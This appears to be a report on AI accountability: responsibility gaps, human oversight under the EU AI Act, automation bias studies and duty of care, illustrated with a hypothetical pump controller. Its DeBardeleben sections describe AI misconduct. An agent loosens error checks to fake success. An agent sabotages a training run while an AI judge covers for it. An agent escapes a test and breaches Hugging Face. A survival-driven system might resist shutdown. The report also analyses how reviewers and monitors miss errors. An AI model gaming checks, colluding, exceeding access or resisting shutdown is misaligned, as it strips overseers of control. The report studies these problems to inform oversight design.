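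| Active responsibility | People who know that they have to prevent harm, and do | The data team thinks its only job is to cut energy bills |

They also point out that a large bureaucracy can produce the same gaps with little or no AI, so learning is not the only cause. Constantino gives a similar example from the Netherlands, where the government used a system called SyRI to combine personal data and identify people who might commit welfare fraud. A court found it unlawful, partly because the government had not revealed how it worked. A more predictable algorithm would not have solved this problem, because the government was unwilling to explain the system.

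The division is useful mainly because the gaps need different remedies. Software that explains its outputs might help the engineer on duty, but it wouldn't make the data team care about old pipes. A new liability rule might get the householders paid without getting them an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise proposals that treat one technical or legal tool as the answer to all four gaps.

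Burton and colleagues instead divide the problem into three gaps: the semantic gap, which contributed to the blackout on the regional grid; a responsibility gap; and a liability gap, in which victims bear their own losses. All three result from unpredictable surroundings, a complex system and the transfer of decisions from people to that system.

Burton and colleagues propose to narrow the responsibility gap at the design stage with reflective equilibrium, a method from the philosopher John Rawls. Engineers and people who know the work judge difficult cases in advance, compare their judgements with general principles, and revise whichever seems less convincing until the two agree. For the pump controller, they might discuss whether to keep the pressure up for fire hydrants when this could burst an old main. A team that has settled this question has more control over what the controller does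 and can explain its choice afterwards. Burton and colleagues accept that the method does not deal with events after the design stage, which is a serious limitation for a system that goes on learning.

### Accountability asymmetry

In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026), a computer scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, focuses more on what stops a bad action before it happens than on who deserves blame. He gives the example of a scientist who has to fix a physics simulation that keeps failing. The scientist could loosen an error check so that the simulation appears to succeed, but knows that colleagues may find out and that this could damage a career. An AI agent with the same task might take the same shortcut with nothing at stake.

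He calls this accountability asymmetry. When an agent causes harm, people and organisations bear the consequences, not the component that selected the action. He argues that the prospect of consequences influences human operators before they act. Liability gives the organisation a reason to be careful, but it affects the agent only through whatever controls the organisation has built.

DeBardeleben considers the objection that regulating the firm is enough, since nobody expects an autopilot to be accountable. He partly agrees, provided that the firm turns its responsibility into controls that take effect before the system acts. Having nothing to lose is therefore less distinctive of AI systems than it sounds, since the same is true of a lift brake. But a brake does not choose between a safe action and a convenient shortcut, so its maker has much less to guard against.

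Giving the system something to lose would not obviously help. DeBardeleben warns that a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its defects to keep its authority. People also sometimes hide mistakes because they fear punishment.

### Separating proposal from approval

DeBardeleben's remedy is that the process proposing an action should not be its only approver and auditor. In one version, one component drafts a change, and a second component that can see the evidence behind the change criticises it. A gate holds sensitive changes for further approval. The component that carries out the change can work only in a restricted space, and an auditor later reviews the whole sequence of actions. Accountants have long separated duties similarly, so that the person who makes payments does not also check the books.

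As with the grid's monitor, the benefit depends on whether the reviewer makes different mistakes from the proposer. Suppose the pump controller proposes 10,000 actions a day, ten of them unsafe. A reviewer that catches nine unsafe actions in ten lets one through a day. But if half of the unsafe actions come from a blind spot that both share, perhaps because neither has data on the new housing estate, the reviewer misses all five of those. It also misses half an action a day, on average, from the other five, so 5.5 get through. A second reviewer with the same blind spot would reduce this only to about 5.05. If each reviewer also wrongly stops 1% of the safe actions, the company must handle about 100 false alarms a day from each.

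DeBardeleben cites simulations by Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed, and an AI judge declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection. He therefore wants reviewers that differ in task, information or design from the system they review, and says this reduces risk but does not prove safety.

The auditor is probably the most useful part for a self-regulating system. A reviewer might approve twenty increases of 0.1 bar one at a time, each reasonable. An auditor who looks at the whole month would see that the pressure had risen by 2 bar.

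The arrangement forces people to decide what each component may do and to keep a record of what it did. A regulator can question them about both, and saying that two other models approved the action would be a poor answer. The components themselves are still not accountable, because an AI reviewer has no more to lose than the AI it reviews.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. While looking for solutions to the test, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to DeBardeleben, the agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days without a human directing each one.

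OpenAI had not expected the agent to attack another company, which seems to support Matthias's argument, but it had told the agent to pursue advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse them, and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben objects to describing the models as having gone "rogue" because, on the available evidence, the agent was still pursuing the goal it had been given.

The incident is also a hard case for his own remedy. A reviewer that judged only whether each attack was likely to succeed might have approved the whole sequence. To stop the attacks, the reviewer would have needed to ask whether the target was part of the test, have enough information to answer, and have the power to cut the connection.

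Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had broken in but could not say which model the agent used, so the forum did not at first know who the actor was. OpenAI identified its own models on 21 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company thus accepted causal responsibility, which is not the same as admitting fault. Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called for far more detail, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. Critics like Toner can act as an informal forum and damage a company's reputation, but they cannot force it to answer.

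The European Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office, which gained that power on 2 August, after the break-in. In September, the Commission said it was looking into an earlier incident, in May, in which thousands of OpenAI agents had allegedly taken control of a German website. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a spokesman confirming that OpenAI had sent an incident report. But *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to file a required report on a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

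In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. The Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In Bovens's terms, the requests marked a shift from voluntary disclosure to accountability.

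By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisation.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, describes it as product legislation built around the moment a product goes on the market. The Commission holds that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of the main training run until they retire the model. This reading fits the purpose of those duties better, since a model that can break out of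 a test can do harm before anybody sells it. But the Act's text is less clear than its purpose, and the Commission has yet to defend its reading in a contested case.

Soares also quotes Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin, who says a provider can tell the Commission that it has fixed the problem, or has shut the model down and moved to another. Even if this is true, the next model could do the same thing, so Pandit would rather ask what powers could prevent a repetition.

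### Named risk owners

One way to deal with the problem of many hands is to decide in advance who is responsible for each risk. Providers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to do this under Commitment 8. The code is voluntary, and providers may show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code.

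The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on interpreting the commitment, sets out four responsibilities that a provider must allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The provider must describe the allocation in its safety framework, give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

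The code concerns systemic risks from the most advanced models, so the supplier of a pump controller would have no reason to sign it. But a water company could divide responsibility in the same way, so that the regulator would know whom to ask first after the flood. Its head of network operations might be responsible for the risk of a burst main, with a risk manager supporting and monitoring that work, an internal auditor checking that the process functions, and a board committee overseeing all of them.

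If the company had done this, the data team could not easily have assumed that someone else was responsible for old pipes, so the roles also help with what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call active responsibility. In the July incident, the same approach would let the Commission ask OpenAI who owned the risk that containment would fail, and what that person had known about it.

Naming a risk owner achieves little if that person cannot delay a test or refuse a deployment. Without that power, the owner is mainly a convenient person to blame, a danger that human supervisors of AI also face. Risk owners also answer first to their own managers, so outsiders may hear only what the company chooses to tell them. Appointing a risk owner does not remove directors' separate legal duties.

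### Legal personality for AI

A more radical proposal is to make the system itself answer in law. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider "electronic person" status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. By 2020, the Parliament had decided that AI systems did not need legal personality. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) takes up a related idea and proposes five criteria for purely legal responsibility, intended to avoid the question of whether machines have minds.

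Supporters can point out that companies are legal persons although they have no minds or bodies. If the law made the pump controller a legal person and required it to hold money or insurance, the householders could claim against it without working out which engineer or firm was at fault.

A company can answer for itself only because people act for it. A court can question its directors, and its owners lose money when it pays. A controller with legal personality would also need people to speak for it and fund it, so the law would still have to decide who they were.

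It could also leave victims worse off. Suppose the flood caused €240,000 of damage and the controller had a fund of €100,000. If the householders could claim only against the controller, they would be €140,000 short, and the supplier would lose no more than it had paid into the fund. Constantino warns that treating AI as fully autonomous could have a similar result, because developers and deployers could use that claim of autonomy to shift responsibility to a system that cannot bear it.

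The law could avoid the shortfall by letting the householders also sue the supplier and the water company, but the controller's legal personality would then add little. To guarantee a source of money, legislators can require the company to carry insurance. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, electronic personhood is one of the legal remedies that may neglect human moral responsibility. The householders could receive a payment from the controller's fund and still have nobody who could explain why the pressure had been so high.

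## Human oversight: what a supervisor can control

If the water company had kept an engineer in its control room on the night of the flood, the householders would have had somebody to question, which no fund in the controller's name could give them. Whether she could have saved the water main is less clear, and depends on what she could see, how much time she had and what she was able to do.

### Approving, monitoring and setting limits

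People can supervise a system in three quite different ways, and a company that advertises a "human in the loop" may mean any of them.

| Form | What the engineer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The controller proposes a pressure, and nothing changes until she agrees | It is slow, and the old setting stays in force while she decides |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | The controller acts by itself, and she can override or stop it | Harm may begin before she reacts |
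| Setting limits in advance | She fixes the highest pressure for each district and the fallback, then reviews the results | She learns of a harmful action only afterwards |

Approving each action gives a supervisor the most control over it, but only limits set in advance work for very large numbers of actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which oversight from "over the loop" scales well but reveals harm to individuals late. Many arrangements combine approval, preset limits and monitoring. On the regional grid, engineers set a range for each substation, responded to the monitor's alarms and decided the cases in which the controller's confidence was low.

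### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the provider's design. Under the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. They must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable supervisors to:

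- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

For a pump controller, halting in a safe state means handing over to a fallback, not just switching off.

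Recital 73 of the Act goes further on limits set in advance. It calls for built-in constraints, "where appropriate", that the system cannot override, and for mechanisms that help a supervisor decide whether, when and how to intervene (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 73*).

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system as the provider's instructions describe. If the deployer has reason to think that following those instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Otherwise the deployer is free to organise its own resources.

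Neither article sets a maximum workload for supervisors or a share of errors they must catch. Article 14 specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody says exactly who the supervisor is or how to enforce the requirement. No single staffing rule would suit both a hospital and a water network, but leaving these questions open makes token compliance easy. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. The duty concerning automation bias is also weak, because a supervisor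 can be fully aware of the bias and still show it.

### Six seconds for each action

A supervisor can prevent harm only if she notices the problem, understands it, has the time and authority to respond, and has an action available that will work.

A company with 50 pumping stations, each of which needs a decision every five minutes, has 600 decisions an hour. If one supervisor has to approve them all, she has six seconds for each. If a proper check takes two minutes, she can make 30 an hour, or 5% of the total, and the company would need 20 supervisors working without a break to check everything. Office work can come close to this pace. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a housing clerk who has forty minutes to check an AI ranking of 200 applicants, which is twelve seconds for each.

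Suppose an AI system takes about 5,000 actions in an eight-hour shift, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. An engineer who checks a random 5% of actions will find one of the five or so dangerous ones roughly every four shifts. If an alarm instead flags the 30 most suspicious actions each hour and catches 80% of the dangerous ones, she will see about four per shift, among 240 alarms. The other 236 will be harmless, so she may well have come to expect false alarms by the time a real one arrives.

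The supervisor still has to meet the remaining conditions. If each of the five conditions is met 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five are met only 59% of the time.

The two failures on the regional grid show that a supervisor needs more than time to act. When the line sensor broke, an engineer had half an hour to act, but no alarm alerted her. On the night of the blackout, she might have seen the voltages at both substations without understanding their combined effect. She may also lack authority, for example if she has to wake a manager before overriding the controller.

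AI agents make noticing and understanding harder because their work often looks convincing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. Experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

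### Experiments on relying too much and too little

People can rely on AI too much or too little. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, defines over-reliance as accepting a draft that contains errors and under-reliance as rejecting one that contains none. Over-reliance can also lead to inaction. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary information, from errors of omission, in which the clinician does nothing because the AI gave no prompt.

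*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a breast screening study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
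|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. But the researchers had invented the suggestions, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong in 30% of cases, so the figures do not predict error rates in practice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar effect in a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their diagnoses, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without help.

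Outside medicine, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants on decisions about teaching. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and lay participants 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same kind of question.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence items, the kind that a system might refer to a person because human judgement should matter most there. Seeing the AI's suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on items that the AI had answered correctly. Where the AI was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and people adopted the wrong suggestion 61% of the time. A grid company may therefore gain little from referring a doubtful set-point to an engineer who can already see the controller's suggested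 value.

Under-reliance gets less attention, though a 2024 study of medical imaging by Gaube and colleagues concluded that it did more harm than over-reliance. A simple calculation shows how that can happen. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, gives the hypothetical example of an AI tool that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors who diagnose 80% correctly. If their errors are independent, then among 1,000 patients a doctor who always prefers her own opinion will correct 80 of the tool's mistakes but replace 180 of its correct diagnoses with wrong ones. She can improve on the tool's accuracy only if she can tell when to overrule it.

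Such losses are common in experiments. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial from the same year with a similar pattern, in which 50 physicians each worked through up to six written diagnostic cases. Those with a language model scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those without, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points above the group without it, so the physicians who had it gained very little from its ability.

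Evidence from public administration is mixed on whether human judgement improves on an algorithm alone. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked participants to assess pretrial case files with and without an algorithm's risk score. Those who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. The best counterexample is *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial in real child protection work with a sample of 4,681. Staff who had an algorithm's support when deciding which cases to investigate focused more on children at greater risk, without mechanically following its predictions, and admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. Grimon and Mills also calculate that staff and algorithm together would be more efficient and equitable than the algorithm alone.

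The difference may arise because child protection workers have information about a family that the algorithm lacks. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found gains where people were already better than the AI. For the water company, this suggests using the engineer where she has knowledge of her own, such as which mains are old, and not asking her to second-guess demand forecasts.

There is less evidence from control rooms than from clinical settings. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in grid operators' control rooms as still at an early stage. The clinical results may also overstate how well oversight works in fast-moving infrastructure, because a radiologist reading one image has far more time than someone supervising 600 actions an hour.

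### The supervisor as a crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that a supervisor with little real control may still be useful to an organisation, because the supervisor can take the blame. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the nearest human operator bears responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

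She argues that control has spread across designers, managers and machines, while ideas about responsibility still focus on the person at the controls. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for instance, much of the blame fell on the operators, although an indicator light had misled them about whether a valve was closed. The water company's engineer would be in a similar position, because the log would show that she approved the fatal pressure but not that she had six seconds to decide.

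Some supervisors are careless, and a rule should not excuse an engineer who slept through a clear alarm. The five conditions help to distinguish careless supervisors from those who could not have prevented the harm. If the engineer could have noticed and understood the danger, and had the time, authority and means to prevent it, then blaming her is at least arguable. If not, the inquiry should turn to whoever designed her job. *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions* (Mayrhofer, 2025) adds that the enterprise is usually easier to identify than the individual and better able to pay, which is a practical reason to look beyond the individual. The law on duty of care sets the legal standard for careful supervision.

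### Oversight as an excuse for a flawed system

Green went further in 2022, after studying 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. His argument has two steps:

1. People are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and overriding only those.
2. The policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms. An agency can adopt a system that would be unacceptable by itself, because a human is supposed to correct it.

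The evidence on reliance supports the first step fairly well, though the child protection trial shows exceptions. The second step depends on how agencies and the public respond to human involvement. In-Mind reports strong evidence that adding a person makes people more willing to accept AI, although evidence that the person reduces its risks is limited. For example, patients may assume that a doctor can explain an AI diagnosis when the doctor understands it no better than they do. The Japanese respondents who found a human in the decision loop reassuring may have assumed something similar.

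Official descriptions can encourage this. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines the entry for a tool called Avola in a public register of algorithms. The entry stresses that caseworkers have the final say. The paper calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance" because caseworkers may defer to a tool that seems to simply apply the law.

Article 14 of the AI Act directs human oversight particularly at risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements, including those on accuracy and robustness. Defenders of the Act can reasonably argue, then, that it does not treat oversight as a substitute for a sound system. This is less reassuring in the case of the pump controller, because its supplier decides for itself whether it has met those requirements.

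Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could review both. This seems reasonable for a system that affects thousands of homes, although a small water company could hardly run its own experiments and would have to rely on evidence from the system's supplier or from other companies.

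### Training, fewer interventions and tests of the supervisor

Training is the usual remedy. Experience protected the radiologists to some extent, and *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a much stronger effect in simulated breast imaging, where the more highly trained doctors had about a tenth of the others' odds of being swayed by AI. But that study was small and used written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from language models if they are also trained to use AI. Explanations from the AI are a poor substitute for training. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes one study in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong.

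Better evidence of competence will not create more time, so the company also has to choose what reaches the supervisor. If fixed limits deal with the obvious dangers and the controller refers ten cases an hour, she has six minutes for each instead of six seconds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several ways to use those minutes well:

- The supervisor makes her own judgement before she sees the recommendation.
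- The system offers a range of values, not a single figure.
- She records a reason when she agrees, as well as when she disagrees.
- Somebody audits a sample of her agreements to see whether she is rubber-stamping.

Most of these measures slow oversight down, which is partly intended. GridOptions, one of the first AI tools introduced into a grid control room, offers operators several plans for relieving an overloaded network. Choosing among them may take more thought than clicking "accept", though an operator could still pick the top one every time. Audits matter because supervisors under pressure find shortcuts. McClune cites a news report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

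A company can also test its supervisors before it relies on them, by mixing known errors into ordinary work. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out that such a test has to measure two things together, catching the AI's errors and leaving its correct output alone. Suppose two engineers each review the same 200 cases, of which 20 are wrong:

| Supervisor | Errors missed | Correct actions stopped |
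|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 0 |
| Engineer A | 2 | 60 |
| Engineer B | 8 | 5 |

Engineer A catches more errors than engineer B but makes 62 mistakes in all, against 13 for engineer B and 20 for the controller alone. If all mistakes were equally harmful, the company would do better with no engineer than with engineer A. But a missed error might burst a main, while a needless stop only wastes some energy. Engineer A becomes a better choice than engineer B once a missed error is more than about nine times as harmful as a needless stop. The company therefore has to decide how much worse a missed error is before it can judge whether its oversight works. It also needs to repeat the test, since the controller and the engineers' habits will change.

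### Whose agency the European advisers want to protect

On 16 November 2026, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, which both advise the European Commission, issued a joint statement on AI. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they recommend enforcing the AI Act without weakening existing law, and matching the pace of deployment to the risk. Lower-risk uses may move faster, but high-risk, highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse uses need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards. The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it, and to keep learning from incidents and near misses. They present this approach as a way to allow innovation while protecting human agency, security, fundamental rights and democratic accountability.

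Whether an action can be undone is a useful guide to whether it deserves a person's attention. On this view, large pressure increases in old districts should need the engineer's approval because they could burst a main, which nobody can undo. Routine adjustments can be left to the controller, since it can correct a slightly wasteful pressure five minutes later. The call for independent evaluation would also be more useful if the evaluators tested the people in the control room along with the software.

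DG Humana, an educational non-profit, asks whose agency such a statement is meant to protect, since the operator, the overseer and the person affected may have different interests. Articles 14 and 26 mainly help the overseer. The householders cannot see the pressure or stop the pumps. However, they may hear a pipe rattling before any sensor detects a problem, and a telephone line to the engineer on duty would give them some influence if she has the authority to lower the pressure.

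## Duty of care: what providers, operators and directors must do

Suppose a householder had rung the engineer about the rattling pipe and nobody had answered. In England, the flooded householders would hardly need to show that this was careless, because section 209 makes the water company pay for damage caused by water escaping from its own pipes. They would have to prove fault if the main had held and the pressure had instead burst old pipes inside four houses, because the water would then have escaped from the householders' own plumbing.

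### Four elements in three legal systems

An English negligence claim has four elements: a duty of care owed to the claimant, a breach of that duty, causation, and damage of a foreseeable kind. Most continental systems require three, which Botero Arcila's *AI Liability in Europe* lists as harm, fault and a causal link between them. Continental courts consider the duty when they decide whether there was fault, so the two approaches differ less than they appear to.

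English judges use the separate duty element to limit who can sue whom. German law does this partly by listing protected interests, such as life, health and property, in section 823 of its Civil Code. German courts also require anyone who creates a danger to take precautions against it. Under Articles 1240 and 1241 of the French Civil Code, anyone whose fault, including carelessness, causes damage must repair it. French law has no separate duty element or list of protected interests.

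For the burst pipes, English, French and German courts would ask much the same thing, whether the company ran its controller as a careful operator would have. They differ more when the loss is purely financial, as when a café closes for two days because the street has no water. English and German courts usually reject such claims between parties with no prior relationship, while a French court may allow one if the loss is certain and direct.

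Very few AI cases have reached the English courts. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs, tried to fill the gap with a legal statement on unintended harm, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted it after a public consultation. Its main conclusion is that existing law can deal with such harm. The statement does not bind any court, but Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

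The water company clearly owes a duty to people whose homes it supplies with pressurised water, but it is less certain whether the firms behind its technology do. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a summary of the statement, the developer of a specialised tool may owe a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, hard for users to detect and harmful. The supplier of the pump controller could easily meet that description. The developer of a general-purpose model is less likely to owe a duty, because the model has so many uses that the developer may not have foreseen the one that caused harm.

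A developer that issues updates to address known risks may take on a duty it did not have before, which seems to reward doing nothing. A&O Shearman argues that staying silent is riskier, because it makes harm more likely and would itself be a breach if a duty exists anyway. A supplier that retrains a controller every month can hardly avoid issuing updates.

### How much care is enough

The *Principles of European Tort Law*, which a group of legal scholars published in 2005, do not bind courts but are a convenient statement of common ground. Article 4:102 requires the conduct of a reasonable person in the circumstances and names six factors that help determine what that is.

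| Factor | In the case of the pump controller |
|---|---|
| Nature and value of the interest at stake | Homes, and possibly lives, against a lower energy bill |
| Dangerousness of the activity | High pressure in a district with old pipes |
| Expertise to be expected | That of a competent water operator |
| Foreseeability of the damage | Old pipes are known to burst under high pressure |
| Closeness or special reliance | Householders cannot change supplier or inspect the pumps |
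| Availability and cost of precautions | A pressure cap is cheap, but replacing every old pipe is not |

The standard of care is objective, so inexperience does not lower it. In 1971 the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, and courts could treat a water company new to AI the same way. Mayrhofer accepts this for German law but thinks courts should distinguish between groups of enterprises and demand more of a wealthy market leader than of a small firm, for which the same precaution is a heavier burden. This is partly fair, but householders' pipes are just as fragile when their supplier is small, and a company that cannot afford to run a learning controller safely can keep operating its pumps without one.

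German courts require only precautions that are "possible" and "reasonable". In a 2009 case about side airbags that went off without a collision, the Federal Court of Justice treated a precaution as possible if specialists had established a solution ready for practical use. So a company would not be careless for lacking a monitor that exists only in a research paper.

Mayrhofer also uses the experiments on human supervisors as evidence of what precautions are possible. If research shows that people resist wrong advice better when they form their own opinion first, a company that never arranged this may have to explain why. But a company cannot have a duty to deceive its staff where the law requires openness, even though hiding a good system's past mistakes or pretending that its advice came from a colleague might make them trust it more.

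In England, judges will probably start from expert evidence and industry guidance, which the Taskforce calls a "useful yardstick". *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) adds that judges may need to examine how the company chose and tested the model, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. Where even the developers cannot say what rules a system has learned, the court will probably look instead at the data they gave it and how they tested its output.

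### What monitoring is worth

The American judge Learned Hand put the last of the six factors into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. A person is careless to omit a precaution if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. European courts do not formally apply this test, though Mayrhofer thinks courts tend to make this kind of comparison without naming it.

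Suppose that monitoring the pump controller would cost €200,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a €50 million loss from 2% to 0.5%. Since some risk remains, the figure to use for *P* is the reduction:

(0.02 − 0.005) × €50,000,000 = €750,000

Spending €200,000 a year on monitoring would save the company an expected €750,000 a year, so leaving it out looks careless. But the burden of a precaution includes any harm it causes. If the monitor wrongly cut off part of the town twice a year, at a cost of €300,000 each time, its burden would be €800,000 a year. That is more than the expected saving, so the company could reasonably refuse it.

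The weak point is the 2%. Nobody has operated such controllers for long enough to know that figure, and the result depends heavily on it. If monitoring always removes three-quarters of the risk, the sums look like this:

| Yearly chance of the loss without monitoring | Expected saving | Worth €200,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | €37,500 | No |
| 0.5% | €187,500 | Not quite |
| 2% | €750,000 | Yes |
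| 5% | €1,875,000 | Yes |

Monitoring becomes worth its cost when the yearly chance of such a loss reaches about 0.53%. The company would need about 560 years without one to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that its risk was lower than that. A hundred similar companies that pooled their records could show it in under six years. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* proposes a central database of failures and near misses partly for this reason. Once a failure appears in the database often enough, other firms can no longer call it unforeseeable.

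Htin, who writes mainly about American law, sees a similar problem with *B*. If a hospital buys a tool because it detects tumours that no doctor can see, asking the doctor to check its findings imposes an almost infinite burden, and the formula would excuse everyone. He would therefore measure the burden by the cost of specific processes, such as training staff for the system's failures. The burden is easier to measure for the pump controller because a monitor has a price.

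A court can still assess whether the company was careless when the probability is unknown. If the company had thought all four chances in the table equally likely, the average saving would have been €712,500, still far more than the cost. The company's lawyers would dispute those weights, and after a flood a judge may be tempted to favour the higher chances. It seems fairer to ask why the company did not know the probability. If a cheap trial would have narrowed the range, the company was careless not to run one. If no trial could have narrowed it, the size of the possible loss is a good reason for caution, but it is harder to call the company careless for taking a different view.

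### Harm that nobody could foresee

Defendants can also turn Matthias's argument about the responsibility gap into a legal one:

1. People have to guard only against harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen.
2. Nobody could have foreseen the particular way in which a self-regulating system failed.
3. Nobody was therefore careless in failing to prevent it.

The Taskforce partly agrees. Mandagere reports that a negligence claim may not succeed if a reasonable programmer would have found it hard to predict how the system failed.

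The usual reply is that the law requires people to foresee only the kind of harm, not how it happens. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Pipes bursting under high pressure are a more ordinary result than that explosion.

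Liability depends heavily on how a judge describes the kind of harm. A year after *Hughes*, the Court of Appeal rejected a claim by a factory worker burned by molten liquid. A lid had slipped into the vat, and a chemical reaction then unknown to the industry made the liquid erupt. A splash would have been foreseeable, but the judges treated the eruption as a different kind of accident. A supplier would try to describe its controller's failure the same way, as an unknown reaction inside the model.

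*Hughes* also does less for the householders than it first appears to. The workmen had already been careless in leaving the manhole unguarded, and the dispute was about whether they had to pay for the surprising result. The householders must first find some carelessness of that sort. They could look for it in four decisions that people made about the controller:

- Selection: did the company check that it was suitable for a district with old pipes?
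- Limits: did anyone set a maximum pressure for that district?
- Monitoring: did anyone compare its behaviour with the original tests after the new estate was built?
- Shutdown: could the person who answered the telephone switch to the fallback?

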